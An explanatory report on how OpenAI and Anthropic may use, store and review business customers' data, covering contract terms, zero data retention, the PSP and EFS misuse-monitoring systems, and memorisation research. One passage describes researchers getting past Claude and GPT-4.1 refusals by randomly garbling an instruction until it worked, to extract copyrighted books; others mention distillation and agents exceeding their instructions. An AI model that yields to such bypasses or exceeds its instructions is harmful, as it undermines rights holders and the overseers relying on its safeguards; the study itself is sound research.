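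Neither lab promises in return to stay out of its customers' markets, so the contracts don't settle Karp's question about whether the labs will "enter our business." Either lab may start selling to insurance buyers, as long as it does not use its customers' content to do so. As Anthropic adds products, its ban on "competing" ones covers more of what its customers might want to build.

### Personal accounts

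These protections don't cover company data that an employee enters into a personal account. OpenAI may use prompts, answers and files from personal accounts to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. Anthropic may train on personal chats unless the user opts out. Even then, the consumer clause that ConductAtlas reproduced lets Anthropic use material that the user gives feedback on or that the company flags for safety review.

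OpenAI's 2025 agreement defines input as what the customer and its users send to the services, which it defines as business products in the customer's account. A confidential forecast that a bank employee pastes into a personal account is therefore not customer content. The employee controls that account's training setting, and the bank may not know the account exists. The bank can discipline the employee but has no contract with the lab to enforce.

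OpenAI's business terms do not cover OpenAI Academy, its free learning site, even for people who sign in with their workspace account.

### Adam Fish's argument about reasoning tokens

The most interesting legal argument on Karp's side is in *Alex Karp was right* (Fish, 2026), a commentary in Fortune. Adam Fish runs Ditto, whose software keeps applications running without the cloud, for customers including US defence programmes and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A. Ditto may well gain business if companies distrust AI that runs in somebody else's data centre. Fish had also recently moved the company off Anthropic's models after a "Supply-Chain Risk designation".

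Fish starts from the definition of customer content as input and output. Customers don't send reasoning tokens and usually can't read them in full. If these tokens are neither input nor output, the customer doesn't own them and the ban on training doesn't apply to them. Fish compares the lab to a consultant who studies a confidential forecast, fills a notebook with calculations, hands over a one-sentence answer and keeps the notebook.

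Fish also argues that the labs know how valuable the record of a model's reasoning is. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning of its o1 model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to help train their own models. Fish reasons that if outputs are worth copying on that scale, the fuller record of how a model reached them must be worth even more.

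The contracts' definitions of output partly support Fish, more so against OpenAI than against Anthropic. OpenAI's phrase, "output from the Services based on the Input", could easily include reasoning, since the model produces it from the input. But clause 4.1 describes output as something customers "receive", and they don't receive hidden reasoning. Anthropic defines outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs". By Fish's own account, Anthropic's API returns the raw reasoning in encrypted form, so customers do receive it, although only Anthropic can decode it.

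Another Anthropic clause supports Fish's argument. In its terms for Covered Models, the highly capable models to which it applies special retention rules, Anthropic reserves the right to keep and review "Inputs, Outputs, and other data" about the models' use, so it evidently recognises some data that is neither input nor output. "Other data" may mean only usage records, but the clause doesn't limit it to them.

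The confidentiality clauses probably close most of the gap. Suppose the forecast shows a bank's loan losses rising to $800 million, and the model writes in its reasoning that this would push the bank's capital below the legal minimum. The $800 million is the bank's own figure, and it remains confidential when the model repeats it. The conclusion about capital is new, so a lab could claim it as its own, but the exemption for independent development covers only what a lab develops without using the customer's confidential information. This conclusion depends entirely on that information. Fish's consultant would normally be bound by a confidentiality agreement that covers the notebook too.

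The contracts may not protect the method. The reasoning might show a good way to test a bank's capital step by step, and a lab could remove every figure and train on the steps. The customer would have trouble proving that the lab had used its confidential information. For most companies, losing the method matters less than losing the forecast, though the loss is more serious if the method came from the customer's prompt, as it would with the insurer's guide.

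OpenAI's public promise is broader than its contract. OpenAI says in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* that by default it does not train on data from its business products, "including inputs or outputs". The word "including" suggests that the promise covers other data too, and reasoning would be an obvious candidate. But the 2025 agreement states that it is the entire agreement between the parties, so a customer might struggle to sue over the web page's promise.

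Fish says the ambiguity is convenient for the labs and not a drafting oversight, but its history suggests that it began as one. Anthropic already defined outputs as responses to prompts in May 2024, months before OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Both labs have revised their contracts since then without adding the one sentence that would settle the point. Neither seems to have responded to Fish publicly. Fish offers no evidence that either lab has trained on a commercial customer's reasoning tokens.

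### One forecast in four accounts

Suppose an analyst at the bank pastes the forecast into a chat and asks how many branches the bank should close. The model works through the figures and recommends closing 40. The lab's systems also record the time, the model and the number of tokens. What the lab may do with each item depends on the account the analyst used.

| Account | Prompt | Reasoning | Answer | Usage record |
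|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, training on | Lab may train on it | Probably the same | Lab may train on it | Outside the training setting |
| Personal, training off | No training, with exceptions | Probably the same | No training, with exceptions | Outside the training setting |
| Business, standard terms | No training | Probably no training | No training | Lab may use it to run the service |
| Business, sharing on | Lab may train on it | Probably the same | Lab may train on it | Lab may use it to run the service |

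The exceptions in the second row are Anthropic's and cover feedback and chats it flags for safety review. "Probably" appears throughout the reasoning column because neither lab's definitions mention reasoning. Under the standard business terms, a lab may still process the forecast to answer the question or look for misuse, and may store it for a time. If the forecast names individual borrowers, OpenAI's data processing addendum requires OpenAI to handle their personal data only on the bank's instructions.

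The rows for personal accounts show what the lab may do under its contract with the analyst. The analyst can't sign away the bank's rights in the forecast, so the bank might still have a claim under trade secret law. But it would first have to find out what had happened, and then explain why it had failed to keep the forecast secret.

### What a customer can do about a breach

Customers have few ways to check whether OpenAI trains on their data. Once a year, OpenAI will give a customer an independent auditor's report on its security policies and controls, but that report need not cover what data goes into training. The data processing addendum also allows an annual inspection at the customer's expense, but only where data protection law requires it and only for personal data. A bank couldn't use it to find out whether OpenAI trained on a forecast that contains no personal data.

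Anthropic's main contract contains no right of audit. A customer can ask Anthropic to destroy the customer's confidential information, but Anthropic may keep what the law requires and copies in automated backups. The 2024 version required each side to tell the other promptly if it suspected a breach of confidentiality, but the confidentiality clause no longer includes that duty.

A lab might owe little in damages for a breach. Suppose the bank pays a lab $2 million a year, and the lab's misuse of the forecast costs the bank $50 million in lost profits. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit other damages to the fees of the previous twelve months, here $2 million. They make no exception for breaches of confidentiality. But the limits apply only as far as the law permits, and a court or arbitrator might not enforce them for deliberate wrongdoing.

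OpenAI's 2025 agreement is more generous. It allows claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality, up to the same twelve months of fees, and lifts that cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The bank could recover at most $2 million for a careless leak, but could in principle claim the full $50 million if OpenAI had deliberately trained on the forecast. ConductAtlas confirms that the twelve-month cap is still in the current edition, but its summary does not mention the exceptions.

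Customers have even less protection when they use beta services. Anthropic limits its liability for these to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is lower, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement excludes all liability for them.

Both labs send most disputes to arbitration and rule out class actions. Arbitration is usually private, so the absence of court judgments against the labs is weak evidence that no customer has had a complaint. A customer can also ask for an order to stop the misuse, but know-how already in a model's weights would be hard to remove. The risk of losing business may deter a lab more than these legal remedies, because companies have other suppliers and proof that a lab had secretly trained on one customer's data would alarm the others.

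The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority over unfair or deceptive data practices, as ConductAtlas notes. It can act on a misleading public promise that isn't part of a contract, even when a customer can't. The FTC could therefore challenge OpenAI if the company broke the promise on its web page about business data.

The agency can also demand documents and testimony from a company before finding any violation. It could therefore ask for internal training records, which the labs' standard contracts give customers no right to see.

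## What the labs store, for how long, and who can read it

OpenAI and Anthropic keep most commercial customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days, mainly to look for misuse, and keep some of them much longer. Software scans the stored text, and employees can read parts of it. Some customers have agreements under which the lab stores almost nothing. On 9 June 2026, three weeks before Karp's interview, Anthropic excluded its most capable models from those agreements.

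### Caches, logs and saved work

Suppose the insurer sends its warehouse guide to a lab through the API. After the lab returns an answer, it may still have the guide in a cache that saves computing time, in a log that it searches for misuse, and among any files or conversations that the insurer's software stored with the lab.

The cache exists because customers often send the same text again and again. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value:

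k = W_K h and v = W_V h

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and W_K and W_V are part of the model's weights. If the next prompt begins with the same guide, the lab can reuse the keys and values instead of recomputing them for 4,000 tokens. OpenAI stores them encrypted for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Anthropic holds them in memory and deletes them when the cache expires, according to its *API and data retention*. The keys and values are not readable text, but someone with the weights could probably reconstruct much of the guide from them.

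Karp was probably thinking of the labs' logs of customers' prompts and answers. By default, OpenAI logs these for nearly every API feature, along with the results from its misuse detectors, and keeps them for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for its API. But Anthropic writes in its developer documentation that it does not retain conversations by default except with certain models. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic often deletes conversations before the limit, so a cautious customer would assume 30 days.

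A company that makes 50,000 requests a day would have 1.5 million exchanges in a 30-day log at any time. Agents add more text because they resend the record of their work so far at every step, so a contract that an agent reads in the first of twenty steps can be logged twenty times.

The labs often keep saved work longer than logs. OpenAI stores uploaded files and fine-tuning data until the customer deletes them, so the insurer's ten thousand past decisions could stay there for years. Anthropic keeps chats in its workplace apps so that users can return to them. A company on the Claude Enterprise plan can choose how long Anthropic keeps its chats, with a minimum of 30 days. Anthropic also stores transcripts of some Claude Code sessions run on employees' machines, for six years by default, for companies that need to audit their staff's use.

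| Stored item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | Up to 24 hours | Until the cache expires |
| API prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Batch jobs (many requests sent at once) | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Text that may break the rules | Longer than 30 days if necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years |

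### Who can read a stored prompt

Software does most of the reading. Both labs run classifiers, programs that score text for signs of fraud, hacking and other misuse.

Anthropic's employees cannot open stored conversations by default, according to the company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. If a classifier flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each viewing is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The document covers Anthropic's most capable models, and it is less clear that all of these safeguards apply to its other models. OpenAI describes fewer limits in its developer documentation. It rules out human review under certain special arrangements, which implies that its staff may review ordinary logs.

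Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that notifies eligible customers within two business days when an Anthropic employee has read their text. The notice gives the employee's department and a reason, such as a safety review, but not the employee's name. The insurer could match the message number in the notice to its own records to see which request the employee had opened. The service doesn't cover the Claude Enterprise chat app, or Claude on Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms for AI models, Foundry and Bedrock. It also records only reading by people, so a customer who receives no notices can't assume that Anthropic's software hasn't examined its text.

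Flagged text also stays longer. Anthropic keeps it for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, so a false alarm in December 2026 could leave the insurer's guide with Anthropic until the end of 2028. Anthropic keeps text connected with a customer's feedback for five years. OpenAI sets no fixed limit and may hold logs for more than 30 days if the law requires it, or if this is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people from harm.

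Courts can also stop the deletion. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those of ordinary API customers. That duty ended in late September 2025. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI kept no logs for them.

Encryption protects the logs from outsiders more than from the lab. OpenAI encrypts business data in storage and on its way across the internet, so a thief who stole a disk could not read it. But OpenAI can read it, because it holds the key unless the customer supplies one. With a customer's own key, a provider typically encrypts a log L with a data key d, encrypts d with the customer's key K, and stores both results:

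E_d(L) and E_K(d)

To read the log, the lab's software must send the customer's key service a request to unlock d. The customer can see and refuse these requests. If the customer disables the key, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*. However, if Anthropic needs a flagged conversation for an investigation, it can encrypt a copy without using the customer's key, and it notifies the customer when it does.

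### Zero data retention

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the lab checks each request for misuse as it comes in and stores neither the prompt nor the answer afterwards. Customers have to apply. OpenAI approves each customer individually and imposes extra requirements, while Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation through its sales team. Neither lab's documentation gives its criteria, so a small firm can't easily tell whether it would qualify. OpenAI also offers a weaker arrangement, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' content out of the misuse logs but still lets them use features that save data.

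ZDR doesn't cover every feature. Suppose the insurer has ZDR, and a developer uploads the guide as a file so that the software needn't send it with every request. Both labs will store the file, because a feature for saving files can't work otherwise. Fine-tuning at OpenAI and batch jobs at both labs fall outside ZDR for similar reasons. Anthropic doesn't block such features for ZDR customers, but if a developer uses one, it treats that as a choice to exclude the data from the agreement, even if the developer has never read the agreement.

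The Claude Enterprise chat app isn't eligible either, although Claude Code is eligible for some Enterprise customers. An underwriter who pastes the guide into the chat app therefore leaves a stored copy, even if the insurer's API requests leave none.

Both labs can keep some data even from requests that ZDR covers. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. As written, OpenAI's ZDR is stricter, because a bank is far more likely to trigger a general misuse classifier than to upload such an image.

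### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic applies special retention rules to models it designates as Covered Models. The first were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* dates their designation to 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to all customers, while only approved partners can use Mythos. From 9 June, Anthropic required everything customers sent to either model, and everything they got back, to be kept for at least 30 days on its own platform and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

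The rule affected only customers with ZDR, since Anthropic already stored everyone else's data. A ZDR customer that tried to use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got an error until it turned on retention for that part of its account. The rest of the account kept ZDR. Customers could also stay with older models. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the stored data remained with the cloud company. Still, a bank that had built its AI policy around ZDR had to accept retention or do without the best model Anthropic sold.

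Anthropic argued that some misuse shows only across many requests. Each request may look like ordinary research, while the whole series shows somebody preparing an attack. A simplified calculation makes the point. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each of the account's requests is only 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. The odds that the account belongs to an attacker after n such requests are

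odds = (1 / 9,999) × 1.5ⁿ

After one request, the odds are about 1 to 6,700, too low for any sensible system to raise an alarm. After thirty, they are about 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. The example overstates how well the method works, because thirty requests from one account are not independent pieces of evidence. But it shows how much evidence a system loses by discarding each request before processing the next.

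It is less obvious that the system has to store the text. A lab could keep a running score for each account and delete the prompts, but it then couldn't recalculate the score if a later request changed what an earlier one meant. Scores also make it harder to spot several accounts sharing one job. Anthropic's reason for storing text therefore seems sound, though it doesn't follow that Anthropic had to store it itself, or that its staff had to be able to read it.

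*OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the policy angered some companies that handle a lot of confidential data and did not want a lab to store or inspect it. Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, even though it sold Fable 5 to its customers through Foundry. Thirty days of traffic from a coding agent can contain much of a company's source code. Some critics also noticed that Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days only in "almost all cases".

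*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later gave Anthropic's account of the complaints. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts. Rules in law, finance and medicine also restrict who may see certain records, so a bank might accept human review of a flagged conversation only if its own staff do the reviewing. Anthropic wrote that customers generally understood the value of retention, though it probably softened what they said.

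### Whether the rule was about training

Anthropic also denied that it had introduced the rule to train on companies' data. It wrote that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will." No outsider can confirm this, but the rule is poor evidence against it, because Anthropic already had plenty of customer data before June that it could have trained on in secret. It stored the prompts of API customers without ZDR for up to 30 days.

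A lab can store prompts without training on them, so an answer to Karp's question "Are you keeping the data?" wouldn't show whether the labs put customers' know-how into their models.

Deleting a prompt doesn't rule out training on it. A lab could train on a prompt on the second day and delete the log on the thirtieth, and the model's weights would still reflect the prompt. Zero data retention (ZDR) gives better protection because the lab keeps no prompts to train on later, but the customer still has to trust the lab not to make a copy.

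In its June announcement, Anthropic promised not to use the retained data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. But this wording still allows it to train a misuse classifier on a customer's prompts. A classifier trained on a bank's traffic to recognise fraud poses little threat to the bank's competitive edge, but a customer that reads "no training" in the headline might be surprised.

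### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's retreat

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for finding misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI staff see the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. It did not name Anthropic, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies in its headline. OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

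Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, the day it released Fable 5.1. Dario Amodei had previewed it on CNBC the week before, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, which also noted that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public. Anthropic said it had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Work on that scale must have begun well before OpenAI's preview, so Anthropic was probably responding to its customers at least as much as to OpenAI.

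Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR. This reversed the June rule only in part:

- The offer covers customers' own internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic.
- It covers the Fable models but not Mythos.
- Anthropic may change or withdraw it, and describes it as temporary.

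Everyone else is still under the 30-day rule. Anthropic has kept adding to the list of Covered Models, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### How the two systems work

With PSP, a ZDR customer keeps its prompts and answers in storage that it sets up and controls. OpenAI's software examines related exchanges together. If it finds a suspicious pattern, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it is. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and, if it wants to appeal, show OpenAI the conversation.

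EFS works in much the same way. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that prompts and answers go to the customer's own cloud account, and that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords and agents that exceed their instructions. When they find something, they create a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security staff take over. Pogorelec also reports that Anthropic does not use the data to train models or classifiers, which closes the gap in the June promise for customers who have EFS.

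OpenAI also has a version of PSP for content stored on its own servers, which it calls Private Retention.

| | PSP with ZDR | Private Retention with PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content lies | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's servers | The customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, by the August preview | The customer |
| What leaves the system | Type and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | Probably the same | A Safety Case for the customer |
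| Who reviews an alert | The customer's staff | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it | The customer's staff |
| Cost | The customer provides the storage | No customer storage needed | No fee from Anthropic, but the customer pays its cloud company |

The EFS column describes the protections a customer gets by turning on every option. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a company that chooses only one gets only that protection. OpenAI's current documentation describes Private Retention logs as encrypted but does not mention customer-held keys.

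Storage should cost little. If each of the 1.5 million exchanges in the earlier example takes up 20 kilobytes, the log comes to 30 gigabytes, or 60 cents a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte. Fees for moving and reading the data are extra, and agents produce far more text. Staff are likely to be the larger expense. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself.

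The two systems differ most in what the lab learns. OpenAI always receives a signal, so it can suspend a customer that ignores its alerts. Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer, and it is less clear what Anthropic itself learns. Alerting the customer works well if a criminal has stolen a bank's password, but badly if the customer is misusing the model. Anthropic may be relying on its eligibility checks to keep such customers out.

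The lab's software can still read the text in both systems. A misuse detector can't use encrypted prompts, so the software has to decrypt them first, whoever holds the key. The customer has to trust that only the alert comes out. In comments on PSP published in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said the design was entirely workable and verification was the hard part. He added that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

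### OpenAI's right to withdraw ZDR

OpenAI presented PSP as a way to keep offering ZDR, but it has reserved the right to withdraw ZDR for a particular model from specific customers if it notifies them in writing beforehand. It may then move them to Private Retention, under which OpenAI stores their content on its own servers but no employee reads it unless the law requires it.

OpenAI can instead impose what it calls Safety Retention if it thinks this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules. For flagged text, these customers are in roughly the same position as Anthropic's customers were in June.

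The labs' policies are more alike than their announcements suggest. Anthropic imposed storage on every zero data retention (ZDR) customer that wanted its best models, then exempted some. OpenAI lets approved customers keep ZDR but can withdraw it from them individually. OpenAI's approach is better for the typical bank, but neither lab offers a bank certainty for years ahead.

### What customers could use by December 2026

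EFS reached its first customers in November. It had entered public beta by 24 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Customers could get it through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, but not yet through Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google's own version of the service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its systems. Companies still have to apply, and applying does not guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

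In August OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers. By November its developer documentation listed ZDR with PSP among the available arrangements and referred customers to a set-up guide, so PSP had moved beyond a preview. It is unclear how many customers use it.

OpenAI also seems to have produced the white paper, since its documentation directs customers to "Appendix A of the Private Safety Processing technical whitepaper" for details of Private Retention. The documentation doesn't date the paper, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met its September deadline.

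## How a lab could learn a customer's know-how

A lab can learn a good deal about its customers without training a model on their prompts. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many data security experts think the labs may have subtler ways to do this.

Suppose the insurer has a private rule for spotting fraud after warehouse fires. It refers a claim to its investigators if the owner raised the cover on the stock in the 60 days before the fire and bought most of that stock from a supplier less than a year old. The investigators find fraud in 40 per cent of the claims that meet both conditions, compared with 2 per cent of all claims. A 3,000-word memo explains the rule, and the insurer's software sends the memo to a lab with every warehouse claim. A rival that learned the two conditions could use them the same day, and a fraudster who learned them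 could avoid referral by buying from an older supplier.

| Route | What reaches the lab | What a rival could get | Do the lab's contracts bar it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on prompts and answers | The memo and the claims | The memo's wording, or a model that applies the rule | Yes, unless the customer agrees |
| Fine-tuning | Past claims and decisions | Nothing, unless it gains access to the insurer's variant | Yes, for any use outside the insurer |
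| Usage statistics | Counts and summaries of tasks | News that insurers use AI to look for fraud | Unclear |
| Engineers working at the insurer | Whatever they see and hear | A fraud product that borrows from the rule | Copying the rule, yes; using general experience, probably not |
| Expertise bought elsewhere | What former fraud investigators know | A similar rule | No |

### How much text a model can recite

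If a lab trained on the insurer's prompts, a later model might repeat the memo to someone else. The probability that a model writes a particular passage of n tokens after a prompt p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Researchers call a passage memorised if training has made the model unusually likely to produce it, and extracted if somebody gets the model to produce it. If the model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it produces the whole passage in about 60 per cent of attempts. At 0.5 per token, a rival would need about 10¹⁵ attempts to extract it.

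Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers garbled the instruction in random ways, for instance by swapping letters for symbols, until one version got through. They then kept asking for more, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel they got these results:

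| Model | Garbled versions tried | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the follow-up requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised well. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and the models could not continue it.

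These attacks start from the true opening of the text, which a rival insurer would not normally have. Ordinary prompts produce far less copied text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three models whose full training data is public, and checked everything the models wrote against that data. When they supplied the first 50 tokens of a training document, between 14 and 52 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. With everyday sentences or sentences on related subjects as prompts, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs were such copies. With no prompt, or a single common word, the models often copied as much as they did when given a document's opening, but most of that text was licences, computer code and templates. The insurer's standard claims letter may therefore be more likely to surface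 by accident than its fraud memo.

A match can also mislead. If a model suggests checking whether the owner raised the cover shortly before the fire, it may never have seen the memo, because any experienced investigator would suggest the same. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked an open model to finish Wikipedia passages. It reproduced 10-token endings that it could not have seen in training about 24 per cent as often as endings that it had seen. They propose comparing each suspect text with similar texts that the model can't have trained on:

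p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

N is the number of comparison texts, and the score measures how readily the model produces a text. Suppose the insurer has 99 other rules, similar in style and length, that it never sent to a lab. If the fraud rule scores higher than all of them, p is 1/100. This means that if the model had never seen the fraud rule, the rule would rank first only one time in a hundred.

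A low score on the test doesn't clear a lab, however, because a model may have memorised text that no prompt brings out. In one experiment on books, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage could be evidence of memorisation, although nobody could prompt the model often enough to see the passage appear. They could calculate such probabilities because they had the model's weights, but a customer that suspects OpenAI or Anthropic usually has only the model's answers.

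### A private memo and a famous book

Harry Potter is a poor guide to what would happen to the memo, because the web is full of copies and quotations of the book. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the best-supported finding in this research is that repeating text in training makes it easier to extract. The paper also notes that larger models need fewer repetitions.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by training their own models. They inserted book passages, biographies and other texts into the training data up to 256 times each, and trained the models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies of a text, the models trained on more data memorised it less well. Models could also forget a text that appeared only early in training.

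Commercial models train on much more than that. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the memo would have to appear 150 times to be as frequent as one copy in 100 billion tokens. On these figures, a company document that appeared in the training data once would be very hard to recover, though a frontier model's greater size makes recovery easier.

But the memo appears often in the lab's logs, because the insurer's software sends it with every claim. At 200 claims a day, a 30-day log contains 6,000 copies. Among 15 trillion tokens, that is as frequent as 40 copies among 100 billion, well within the range *Hubble* tested. A lab that trained on its logs would have good reason to remove the duplicates first, since doing so reduces memorisation and often improves the model. It would also be more likely to use the logs in a later, smaller round of training, with less other text to dilute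 the memo. The insurer's best protection is that the lab doesn't train on the memo.

Studies differ on whether unusual wording makes text easier for a model to memorise. *Memory Dial* (2026) found that rare sequences remained harder to memorise than common ones, even when the researchers pushed the model to memorise more. But *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that a very small model, trained on more text than it could absorb, memorised the documents with the rarest words best. It could recite one Japanese passage from a single token. The two experiments measured different things. Text with rare words is harder to predict, but an odd word can also help the model recall the particular document it came from. If so, a list of strangely named suppliers would be more exposed than a rule in plain English.

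### Learning the rule without the words

A model can also learn a method without being able to reproduce the text it was trained on. Suppose a lab trains a model on 10,000 of the insurer's claims, each with the investigators' decision. The model may learn to treat a recent rise in cover together with a new supplier as a warning sign. A rival could then paste in its own claims and ask the model which ones look suspicious.

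If the rival checks 25 claims at random, it would find an average of 0.5 fraudulent ones, compared with ten if it checks 25 that meet both conditions. The model's answers need not repeat any sentence from the memo, so a search for copied text could find nothing.

The rival would probably get something like a blend of insurers' rules, because the model would also learn from the decisions of other insurers, some of which use different or worse rules. That would still hurt the best insurer. If it catches half of all fraud and its competitors catch 30 per cent, a shared model that catches 45 per cent would not improve its results but would let competitors close most of the gap.

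A lab could measure this effect. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a standard measure called counterfactual memorisation, which compares models that trained on an example x with models that didn't:

mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

To adapt this to the fraud rule, the lab would train models with and without the insurer's records and compare how well they detect fraud in new claims. The insurer can't run this comparison because it can't train the lab's model. So the customer has no good test for the kind of loss Karp described, in which know-how moves into the weights, and the extraction experiments provide little evidence for or against it.

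### What distillation shows

Distillation proves that ability can travel through ordinary exchanges. The copying developer trains its own model to make the stronger model's answers more likely:

L(θ) = −Σ log P(answer token | question, earlier answer tokens; θ)

Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax involved more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One large company could produce that many in 320 days at 50,000 requests a day.

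But the Chinese developers wanted those 16 million exchanges because the answers came from Claude, a better model than their own. The answers in an Anthropic customer's log also come from Claude, so training on them would mostly teach Claude what it can already do. Adam Fish's argument about reasoning tokens has the same weakness, because a record of a model's reasoning is valuable to a competitor that lacks the model but much less so to the lab that built it.

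The lab's new information comes from what the customer adds, such as the memo, a correction or the eventual result. Suppose the model calls a claim genuine, and an investigator replies that the supplier was set up three weeks before the fire and that the owner has since confessed. That reply is more useful to a lab than a large batch of tidied-up emails. The 16 million exchanges don't show how much of this material a typical log contains. The developers had presumably chosen their questions carefully, which an insurer's staff don't do.

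### Fine-tuning on a customer's data

With fine-tuning, the customer hands over its best material on purpose, in this case the 10,000 decisions and perhaps the memo.

The memo would make up a far larger share of this training set. If the decisions average 500 tokens each, the set has about 5 million tokens, and a 4,000-token memo is roughly one part in 1,250, compared with one part in 3.75 billion in a training run of 15 trillion tokens. Developers also often train on a small set several times, which repeats the memo.

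Researchers typically test what a fine-tuned variant has memorised by giving it the first half of each training text and checking whether it produces the second. They also let the model write freely and use statistical tests to discard passages that probably don't come from the training set, according to *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. Both methods require access to the variant, which a rival doesn't have as long as the lab runs it only for the insurer, as the contracts require. A leak is more likely to come from the insurer itself, if it puts the variant behind a public chatbot that a competitor's staff can question.

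There seems to be no public report of OpenAI or Anthropic using one customer's fine-tuned variant to serve another.

### Statistics on how customers use the models

The labs openly study what businesses do with their models. According to *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (Chavez, 2026), Anthropic analyses a million API transcripts for each of its Economic Index reports on how people use Claude at work, and OpenAI has studied 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI sorted the messages by task and job title and matched them with the organisations' financial results.

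Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this kind of work. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude describes each group. Analysts see the groups and their sizes, and Clio drops groups that are too small. Anthropic first used it on chats from its consumer app.

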